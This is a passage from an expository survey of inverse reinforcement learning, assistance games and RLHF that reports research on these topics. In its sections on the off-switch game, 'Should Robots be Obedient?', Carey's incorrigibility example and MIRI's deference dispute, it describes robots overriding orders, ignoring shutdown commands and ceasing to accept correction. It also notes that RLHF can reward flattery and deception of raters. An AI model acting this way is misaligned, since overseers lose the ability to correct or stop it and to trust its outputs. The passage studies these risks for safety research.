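The same reasoning gives every plausible explanation an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R). For example, a woman might walk to the library because she likes it and is good at getting what she likes. She would behave in exactly the same way if she disliked it and were equally good at getting what she dislikes. The two descriptions differ only by two minus signs, so they have about the same complexity.

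The argument so far depends on an assumption about the programming language, because the same program can be short in one language and long in another. Somebody could design a language in which the correct pair of planner and reward function is written as the single character "0". Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which short programs can perform basic operations such as finding a maximum, changing a sign and applying a planner to a reward function. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

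They also need to show that the correct explanation is more complex than the three simple ones, which they conjecture but do not prove. Their main reason is that a correct explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is, and the policy does not contain this information. They give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The three simple pairs need almost no information about mistakes, because in each pair the person is either never mistaken or as mistaken as possible at every step.

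Mindermann and Armstrong add that people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple rule for deriving someone's goals from their behaviour. They call this indicative but not a proof.

Much of the argument depends on the conjecture. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a 20-bit difference in length changes the probability by a factor of about a million. If the correct explanation needs hundreds of bits that the policy does not contain, the prior will overwhelmingly favour the useless ones. But the shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself generate that behaviour from goals and biases. In that case, the correct explanation could be about as short as the useless ones, and which one the prior favoured would depend on small details of the programming language. Simplicity would still not identify the goal reliably,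 but it would not strongly favour a wrong explanation.

Other measures of simplicity run into similar problems. Including a program's running time in the measure doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, because it takes barely longer to run than the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the pair with no rewards, and limiting only the planner's favours the rational and anti-rational pairs. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three pairs, but an explanation could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the rational planner in the rest.

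### Why more environments are no help

Amin and Singh showed that observing an optimal demonstrator in varied environments can remove most of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. Cao and colleagues showed the same for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

Both results assume that the planner is known. Without that assumption, observing behaviour in new environments cannot distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), because both pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment. When a barrier blocks the direct route to the library, the woman who likes libraries takes the long way round, and so does the woman who dislikes libraries and always does what is worst for her.

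The Boltzmann rule shows the same problem for a single choice. The rule contains only the product β × Q, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. As we saw earlier, this product makes it impossible to recover the scale of the rewards from choices alone, which is fairly harmless. If β can be negative, it is also impossible to tell whether the person wants what they tend to choose or wants to avoid it. Researchers who require β to be positive rule out the second possibility by assumption, though few readers would object to that assumption.

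Beliefs can play the same role as biases. Rawat and Rust explain that a policy does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together unless the researcher restricts them. On the street with three places and two actions, the observer would have to use three choice frequencies to infer six rewards, a discount factor and twelve independent probabilities for the woman's beliefs about where each step leads. Economists often reduce the problem by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption rules out the man with the swapped routes before anyone has observed him.

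### Limiting the possible planners

In practice, researchers consider only a few planners. Evans and colleagues did so in their study of the donut shop and the vegetarian café, and inferred preferences and biases with some success. Armstrong and Mindermann re-examined that study in light of their theorems and counted six planners: the noisily rational, Naive and Sophisticated agents, each in one version that knows which restaurants are open and one that is unsure. None of the six is anti-rational. They write that, with so few candidates, it is no surprise that the inference works.

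They do not mean this as a criticism, since their own theorem implies that some such restriction is necessary. But they point out that ambiguity remains even among the six. The model classified an agent who gave in to temptation as either very noisy or Naive. A noisy agent with strong preferences behaves much like a less noisy agent with weak preferences between restaurants, so the data narrow down the combination of planner and reward function more than the reward function alone.

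A researcher can also fix the reward function and infer the rest. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players, in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. This was possible because they could reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take. Sport suits this approach unusually well because the rules define the goal, whereas in other settings the goal is usually what the observer wants to find out.

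Choosing a list of planners means judging what sort of mistakes people make. If the list leaves out a mistake that a person makes, the observer will attribute the resulting behaviour to her goals. Steinhardt and Evans described this danger in 2017.

### Assuming that people are roughly competent

A more general reply is that people are mostly good at getting what they want, at least in familiar situations. This assumption rules out the anti-rational and indifferent planners without a list of biases. Shah and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they tried to learn the planner from data.

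Assuming that the man is competent still isn't enough to infer his goals. He is most competent under the rational pair, where he gets the full reward at every step because the reward function gives 1 to whatever he does. An observer who looked only for the explanation that makes him most competent would choose this pair and go back to copying him. The observer also has to assume something about the reward function, for example that it depends on a few features of the routes and not directly on what he does.

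One justification for assuming competence is that biases may be a sensible use of limited brainpower. A shortcut that goes wrong in a casino might have served people's ancestors well. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that this idea could in theory indicate which planners are plausible, but they think it would be extremely difficult to apply. They also object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

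More recent work states the assumption as an explicit number. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses no planner. Someone declares an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and the observer keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

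Suppose one commuter always goes left, which is at most 0.1 worse than the best route, and another always takes the middle route, which is at most 0.2 worse. Rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for left, middle and right satisfy both limits. Rewards of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 do not, because going left would then be 0.4 worse than going right. Each additional commuter adds another limit, which can only rule out candidate rewards.

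Kim and colleagues proved that this method can recover the reward functions that fit an optimal demonstrator even if every actual demonstrator is far from optimal. For this to work, each seriously wrong reward function must be excluded by some demonstrator's declared limit, which requires nearly exact limits. A limit set too low may exclude the true reward function. It is also hard to see how to measure a person's shortfall without already knowing what the person wants. Even with correct limits, rewards of ⅓ for each route always pass, since nobody can do badly when all routes are equally good. Kim and colleagues need a further rule to avoid such answers.

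*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes a narrower assumption. Its robot first learns from unguided demonstrations and then asks for more, directing the person's attention to features that the earlier ones left unclear. The researchers give a high rationality parameter to the features the robot asked the person to attend to, and a low one to the others. Someone whom a robot has just asked to keep a cup away from a laptop will plausibly take care to do so. But the researchers set these values by hand, and the demonstrations do not establish them.

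In a game, the observer has to make assumptions about several players. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to recover a reward function that preserves the players' strategic behaviour, which is easier than recovering the exact one. The approach still relies on some players being approximately optimal. Even then, observing a single fixed pair of policies can leave the reward function undetermined, and in some cases no reward function learned from that pair is guaranteed to preserve the behaviour.

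Full competence would not remove every ambiguity either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI system that always chooses what it expects to be best. The observer can see how good the outcomes are, and knows that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it learned. But the observer does not know the system's model of why those effects occur.

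In one example, a system chooses between two treatments whose effects depend on blood pressure. It must then choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease match everything the observer has seen. One model implies good outcomes for 80% of these patients under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. The other implies 40% under treatment 1 and 80% under treatment 0. The observer can't tell which model the system has, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

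Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when past behaviour rules out a choice in a new environment. The condition is easier to satisfy when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. They also prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful, because that judgement depends on what the system thinks would have happened otherwise.

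Rawat and Rust report that for certain changes to the environment, every reward function that fits a person's behaviour leads to the same prediction of what the person will do next. That might be all a planner of a new road needs. However, these results still assume that the person is maximising a reward, so they do not help to establish which actions are mistakes.

### Asking people, or looking inside their heads

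Asking people what they want does not solve the problem, because speaking is also behaviour, and Christiano's lookup table already includes everything the person would say in answer to any question. The man with the swapped routes could tell a friend that he was going left to see the market, but an anti-rational man who wanted the river might say the same thing. The remark is informative only if the observer assumes that the speaker means what he says.

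That assumption is reasonable for a question about which route passes the market, but less so when people have to judge their own rationality. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research showing that people have blind spots about their own biases and that the order of the questions can change the values they report. A system that asked the man would therefore also have to decide which wording and order reveal what he really thinks.

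Information about how a person reaches a decision could help separate their goals from their mistakes when the decision alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which settles the bet, rather than folding and giving up the hand.

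Suppose Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money, in which case she has probably worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is likely to be weaker than hers. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she has read his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand, and calls because she expects to lose. Her reward function in the first case is the exact negative of the one in the second.

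If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to distinguish between two goals that could both lead her to call. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below half.

This works only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. A programmer's labels suggest what each part of a program is for, although they could mislead. A brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to decide which patterns of activity are beliefs and which are desires. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a version of the old philosophical problem of how symbols get their meaning. Knowledge of the brain would add evidence, but interpreting it would require assumptions of the same general kind.

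Observers of a real Alice would probably watch her in other games, including some in which she knew what Bob was holding. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually settle the question for human observers, and explain that they bring many assumptions about other people.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonably rational behaviour, and that these cannot come from observation alone. They connect this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be the case without a further premise. Here the facts are the person's behaviour, and the missing premise is an account of how her goals influence it.

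Bayes' rule shows where the premise enters. To judge a reward function R, the observer has to know how probable the behaviour π would be if R were correct:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over the planners p. The observed behaviour cannot supply P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. In the example of the man with the swapped routes, P(p) was the chance that he had them swapped, and the system's choice of route depended on it however many walks the system saw.

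People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree about them. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They see this as a reason for optimism, because a system might need only a few of these assumptions to infer goals from data. In 2018 they had no list of the assumptions needed, and left the search for one to later work.

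The assumptions that people share also vary between cultures. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An account of someone's goals and mistakes therefore partly reflects the person who wrote it, including their culture. Some accounts can still be better than others, but reasonable people could dispute a designer's choice among them.

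The choice also determines whether a system has helped someone or manipulated them. Suppose an advertisement changes what a man buys. He may be rational and now want the product, or he may want what he always wanted but the advertisement has interfered with his ability to pursue it. Both explanations fit his purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides a person's goals when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour earns much less reward than it could, as measured by their own reward function. Applying this definition requires first deciding what that reward function is.

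Knowing the right reward function would not solve the problem. An irrational person gets less reward than she could, so a system that maximises her reward has an incentive to take control of her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their mathematics does not yet include anything like a person's right to decide for herself.

### Whether people have one reward function

All of these results assume that there is a true reward function to find, but Christiano was not sure there is one. He wrote that progress in cognitive science might reveal what people want, but seemed much more likely to show that the question was not well defined. He also doubted that there is a clear answer to what a "perfect" version of a human would do. He thought that any principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what someone trying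 to help people is looking for.

The experiments that Mindermann and Armstrong use as evidence of complexity can also support this doubt. If an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for a bottle of wine, she may have a fixed valuation that the number distorts, or she may have had no definite valuation until somebody asked. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common choices conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side. It is not obvious whether their earlier or later view should count as their real preference.

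Formally, some reward function always fits a person's behaviour. If the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, it can assign 1 to whatever the person would do at each point, including every change of mind. This is the rational pair again, and it fits consistent and inconsistent people equally well. It remains an open question whether any reward function that fits should also count as what the person wants.

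The regret theorem assumes that a person has a true reward function. If her goals are partly unsettled, several policies may be equally defensible, and no single standard can establish that a system has surpassed her. The problem is mildest in the narrow domains that Christiano set aside. For example, someone driving to the airport may have no settled view about scenery, but she wants to catch her flight.

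One reader of the reposted essay suggested that, as a fallback when a person's preference is undefined or very uncertain, the system could try to preserve her ability to choose for herself, even if this predictably satisfies her preferences less well. That rule is also a normative assumption, and her behaviour could not show that it is right.

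## Assistants that infer the goal while they act, from 2016

Most of the systems described so far first learn from a person and then act alone. From 2016, a group at the University of California, Berkeley studied systems that act while the person is still there. Such a system can ask a question, or try something and see whether the person objects. The person knows that the system is learning and can behave in a way that makes the goal easier to infer.

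*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts with the example of a person making coffee in the morning. A robot watching this could infer that coffee is rewarding and try to get coffee for itself, when its goal should be for the person to have coffee. A less obvious problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot. Someone who wanted the robot to take over would also show it where the spare supplies are, even though that doesn't help make today's coffee.

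### A game with one shared reward

They model the situation as a game between a human and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The game is an MDP with two players. At each step, both see the current state s, the human chooses an action a_H, the robot chooses an action a_R, and both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

The reward parameters θ describe what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values and must learn more from the human's actions. Because they share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, without a separate reward for doing either.

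Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, but they treated the human as part of the environment, with no reason to teach the assistant. Researchers now call the wider family of such models "assistance games". In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest base case.

Ordinary IRL is one way to play the game. If the human acts as though the robot were not there, the robot's best response is to infer θ from her actions and then act on its average estimate of θ once it is alone.

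### Why the human may do better by teaching

The human can sometimes get more reward overall by choosing an action that gives less reward at first. In the paper's example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

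Under the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would do so only at exactly 0.5. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it helps just when her preference is weak.

Taking one of each is not a mistake, and it doesn't mean that she likes both items equally. A robot that expects her to ignore the robot would infer from this action that θ is exactly 0.5, while one that expects her to teach would infer the wider range. Both robots make 50 of each here, but in other games the two inferences could lead to different actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done with other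 goals.

### Planning with a hidden goal

Games in which each player has private information are very hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. In CIRL, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make one of each if θ is between 0.45 and 0.55".

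The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. The hidden part is θ, so the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ, rather than the full history.

POMDPs are still difficult to solve, and *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described solving CIRL games as intractable until then. The reduction to a POMDP also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let the human and the robot each learn a near-optimal policy over repeated interactions, though people may not learn in a similar way.

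### The teaching experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested an approximate form of teaching in simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time, and the robot then acted alone from a random starting point. The robot used maximum entropy IRL, so it took the demonstration at face value. One version of the human simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose the path that maximised

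(reward of the path) − η × (distance between the path's features and the target features)²,

where the target features are the ones the robot would expect from someone with her θ, and η sets how much she cares about teaching. In their illustration, the first human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The second visited both of the good areas.

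They ran both versions on 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features. Teaching led to lower regret and more accurate reward estimates in each case. The teacher did best when the rationality parameter that the robot assumed was neither very low nor very high. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same path for many different reward functions, so the human can't show which is hers.

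No people took part, and the simulated teacher's method was designed around how the robot learned. The experiment shows that teaching can help, but not that people would teach well.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that an assistant now drives the man with three routes to work. The left, middle and right routes are worth 3, 2 and 0 to him under goal A, and 0, 2 and 3 under goal B. The assistant gives goal A a probability of p and can ask him which goal he has, but the interruption costs him c. If he always answers correctly, asking earns 3 − c. Without asking, the best route earns the largest of 3p, 2 and 3(1 − p). The assistant should therefore ask when

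c < 3 − max(3p, 2, 3(1 − p)).

When p is 0.5, the assistant would take the middle route without the answer, so the answer is worth 1. After the assistant has seen him walk left once, p is 0.95 and the answer is worth 0.14. After it has seen him walk left twice and then take the middle route, p is 0.998 and the answer is worth about 0.007.

A question is worth less when the answer is unreliable. If he answers correctly nine times in ten, the question is worth 0.7 when p is 0.5. A question has value only if some answer would change what the assistant does, so after one walk to the left, this one is worth nothing. Even if he said he liked the market, goal A would still have a probability of 0.69, and left would still be the best route.

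A robot can also check what a person wants by letting her veto an action. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), from the same group as CIRL, studies a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 3 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 1.4 on average. If she always judges the plan correctly, waiting is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If she judges wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 2.4 − 3.4e, so the robot does better to act without her once e exceeds about 0.29.

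The robot's incentive to wait thus depends on its uncertainty and on how far it trusts the human's judgement. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But *The Off-Switch Game* also finds that making the robot more uncertain than necessary lowers the value it can achieve.

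*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this reasoning to conversations. Users can set penalties for reading a question, writing an answer or getting the wrong result. The assistant predicts replies by having a language model play a user with each possible intent. To make the tests more realistic, the researchers used a different language model to simulate the actual user, so the assistant's model of the user was never exactly right.

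### Helping people build houses

Early assistance games were small, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In one experiment in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), an assistant had to help a simulated partner collect shapes without knowing which shape to look for. It moved along with the partner until an action revealed the target, then started collecting by itself. In another experiment, people scored significantly higher with a trained assistant than alone.

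Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied a much larger game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, and they share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one. The assistant can't ask questions in words, so it has to learn from which blocks the person places and breaks.

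The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It searches through possible sequences of actions, using these predictions in place of the blueprint and the real person. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm had to learn to predict the goal and act on it at the same time. Even after careful tuning, it built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues think the standard algorithm mostly learned early on that placing blocks tends to be a mistake, so it did very little.

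Training requires a simulated human, and they compared several. Some were designed to earn reward, including one that approximates a Boltzmann-rational builder. Others imitated recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. A third type combined imitation with planning. The table shows each model's error in predicting the actions of real people building alone (lower is better) and how much of a house the model finished in ten minutes.

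| Human model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | House finished |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that only maximized reward built much faster than people, predicted people's actions badly, and produced the worst assistants. The models that only imitated people predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained their final assistant with the combined model.

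AssistanceZero was compared with two assistants that resemble products based on language models. One predicted the person's next action and took it when confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The other was trained further to copy an expert human assistant. The simulated human needed 245 block changes to build alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero.

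Sixteen people in a study each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the helpfulness of the copying assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and an expert human at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar ones.

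This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal quickly enough to be useful. It is weaker evidence that an assistant can separate goals from systematic mistakes, because participants had a blueprint showing exactly what to build, and the assistant was given the rule linking the blueprint to the reward.

### Raters instead of demonstrators

The study did not include the usual method for training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, raters compare responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Laidlaw and colleagues left RLHF out partly because raters would struggle to judge single moves in Minecraft, such as a step to the left.

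Reward models usually make the same noisy-choice assumption as Boltzmann-rational IRL, but apply it to judgements. If responses x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), a rater prefers x with probability

exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%. Training minimises a pairwise ranking loss to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

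Systematic errors cause the same trouble here as in demonstrations. Suppose an accurate answer would serve people better than a flattering one, but raters choose the flattering one 73% of the time. The reward model scores the flattering answer 1 point higher, and the language model learns to flatter. The formula also can't distinguish carelessness from disagreement. If 73% of raters firmly prefer one answer and 27% firmly prefer the other, the reward model learns the same 1-point difference, and the minority's view counts as noise.

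Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF may reward deception because raters can be fooled. They add that rating one response at a time discourages clarifying questions, which only help later in the conversation. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading them. Training requires a source for that reward, which in Minecraft was the blueprint. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one language model could play a user with a written task and another could judge whether the assistant completed it. They have not tested this, and an assistant could still gain by fooling the judge.

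Other researchers use IRL to study language models after training. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. It assumed the speaker follows the Boltzmann rule, with the value of a remark being a weighted sum of being informative, being kind and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. It then inferred the weights from the models' choices.

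Instructing the models to be informative or kind shifted their weights in the expected directions, and more strongly than the same goals shift people's weights. In eight training runs on open models, the biggest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. The weights describe the models' behaviour only in terms of the assumed motives, so omitting a motive would distort them.

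### An assistant that stops asking

The main objection to assistance games is that an assistant with a wrong model of the person can become confident in the wrong goal. For example, the man who likes the market mixes up the routes. After his three walks, an assistant that allows only for random errors values asking him a question at 0.007, when the answer would be worth 3. It therefore doesn't ask, and drives him along the river every day.

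He might object, but one objection would not be enough. If the assistant assumes that his statements are right nine times in ten and treats each as separate evidence, he has to say three times that he prefers the market before the assistant stops going left and takes the middle route. He has to say it a fourth time before the assistant goes right.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a similar trade-off with a robot that can override orders. A robot that always obeys can never do better than its orders. They proved that a robot with a correct model that infers the goal behind the orders does at least as well on average, and better if the human makes mistakes. But in simulations, robots whose models left out features the human cared about overrode orders too often, and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. Robots whose models included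 irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still eventually gained the full advantage of inferring the goal. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain each one taken alone. A robot that uses the most likely reward weights should nearly always agree with an order when that order is its only evidence. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this test helped robots with missing features without making the others worse.

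*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that other errors would pass this test. Suppose a robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly but always performs the bad version.

In Carey's main example, a safe action is worth 1, while a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the −50 into 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, and ignores an order to shut down. As a result, the human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 that the human could gain in any game. A hard-wired shutdown command solves the problem, unless the robot can avoid situations where the human would use it.

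Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small enough to verify and should work even if the rest of the system is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate rewards ranked by priority, so that the system considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. Both proposals keep the system open to correction by means other than uncertainty about the human's goal.

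Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains a related dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. MIRI argues that an assistant will stop deferring once it has learned all it can about what people want. This may do little harm if the assistant has learned correctly, but if its model is wrong, it may stop accepting corrections while it still needs them.

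Another reply is to give the assistant a better model of human error. If it had assigned a 50% chance to the man having the routes swapped, his walks would have left both goals equally likely, and it would have valued a question at 1. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that infers a person's biases and reward function together while giving advice. The assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) estimates the limits of a person's memory and decides what to remind them of. These methods help only with errors that their models include. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that current methods cannot keep track of the uncertainty that a truly advanced assistant would need to track.

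*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which reward function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. An assistant can avoid both questions by not inferring a goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trains assistants to increase a person's control over their surroundings, whatever the person wants to do. Such an assistant can't be wrong about the man's goal, but it has no basis for telling him he is on the wrong route.

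## Learning the demonstrator's errors from data, from 2019

A demonstrator model accounts only for the errors that a researcher thought to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid this limit by training a neural network to learn the demonstrator's planner from behaviour.

One of their examples is a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses it because she, like many people, underestimates how long tasks take. A model that allows only for random errors cannot be used to tell whether she wanted to finish earlier or later than she did. A model built for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and a system that acted on this might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

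### Extra assumptions

By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the rewards, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions.

They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and implemented this by using one network for all the tasks. Shah told Filan that he could not define "the same way" formally, because a planner with a separate rule for every task still counts as one planner. He relied instead on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules. The paper calls the assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

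This assumption does not exclude the anti-rational planner, which pursues the worst outcome for the opposite goal in every task alike. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two methods, each with a further assumption:

- In the known-rewards method, the researcher knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks and uses those tasks to learn how the person plans.
- In the near-optimal method, the researcher knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person plans fairly well.

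### Training the network

The network is modelled on value iteration, a standard way to compute an optimal policy. Value iteration starts with a rough value for every state. In each round, it calculates the Q-value of each action from the current values of the states that may follow, then sets each state's value to its highest Q-value. After enough rounds, the values settle. The network performs ten such rounds but learns from data how to combine the values of neighbouring squares. With suitable weights, it can represent a demonstrator who overestimates the chance of slipping.

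The network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any weight or reward would change the predicted actions. Researchers can therefore hold the rewards fixed and train the weights to predict the person's actions as well as possible, or hold the weights fixed and train the rewards instead.

The known-rewards method learns the weights from the tasks with known rewards, freezes them, and then infers the rewards in the other tasks.

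The near-optimal method first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal agent in random tasks, without any data from the person. It then uses this network to make a first estimate of the person's rewards, and finally adjusts the network's weights and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour more closely. Because training starts from an optimal planner and changes it gradually, the final planner tends to still be fairly good. Shah told Filan that this was simply the first approach that occurred to him, and agreed that a direct penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would be easier to control.

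### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested the methods on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a reward or a penalty and moves sometimes slipped sideways. They simulated six demonstrators. One was optimal, two were the Naive and Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, one was a myopic planner that considered only nearby rewards, and two were overconfident and underconfident planners that misjudged the chance of slipping. Each also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule.

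Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the known-rewards method also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. To score a method, the researchers computed the optimal policy for the rewards it inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward that policy earned. They compared the two methods with networks trained to copy an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, and with an exact planner, a version of value iteration with no learned parameters. The table gives average scores.

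| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Known-rewards method | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Near-optimal method | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Near-optimal method without its optimal starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
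| Exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Among the networks, those that learned the planner did better on average than those that assumed one. The gains were largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the noisy Naive demonstrator, the known-rewards method scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for the network that assumed only Boltzmann noise. Shah told Filan that he was surprised by how little it helped to know most of the rewards.

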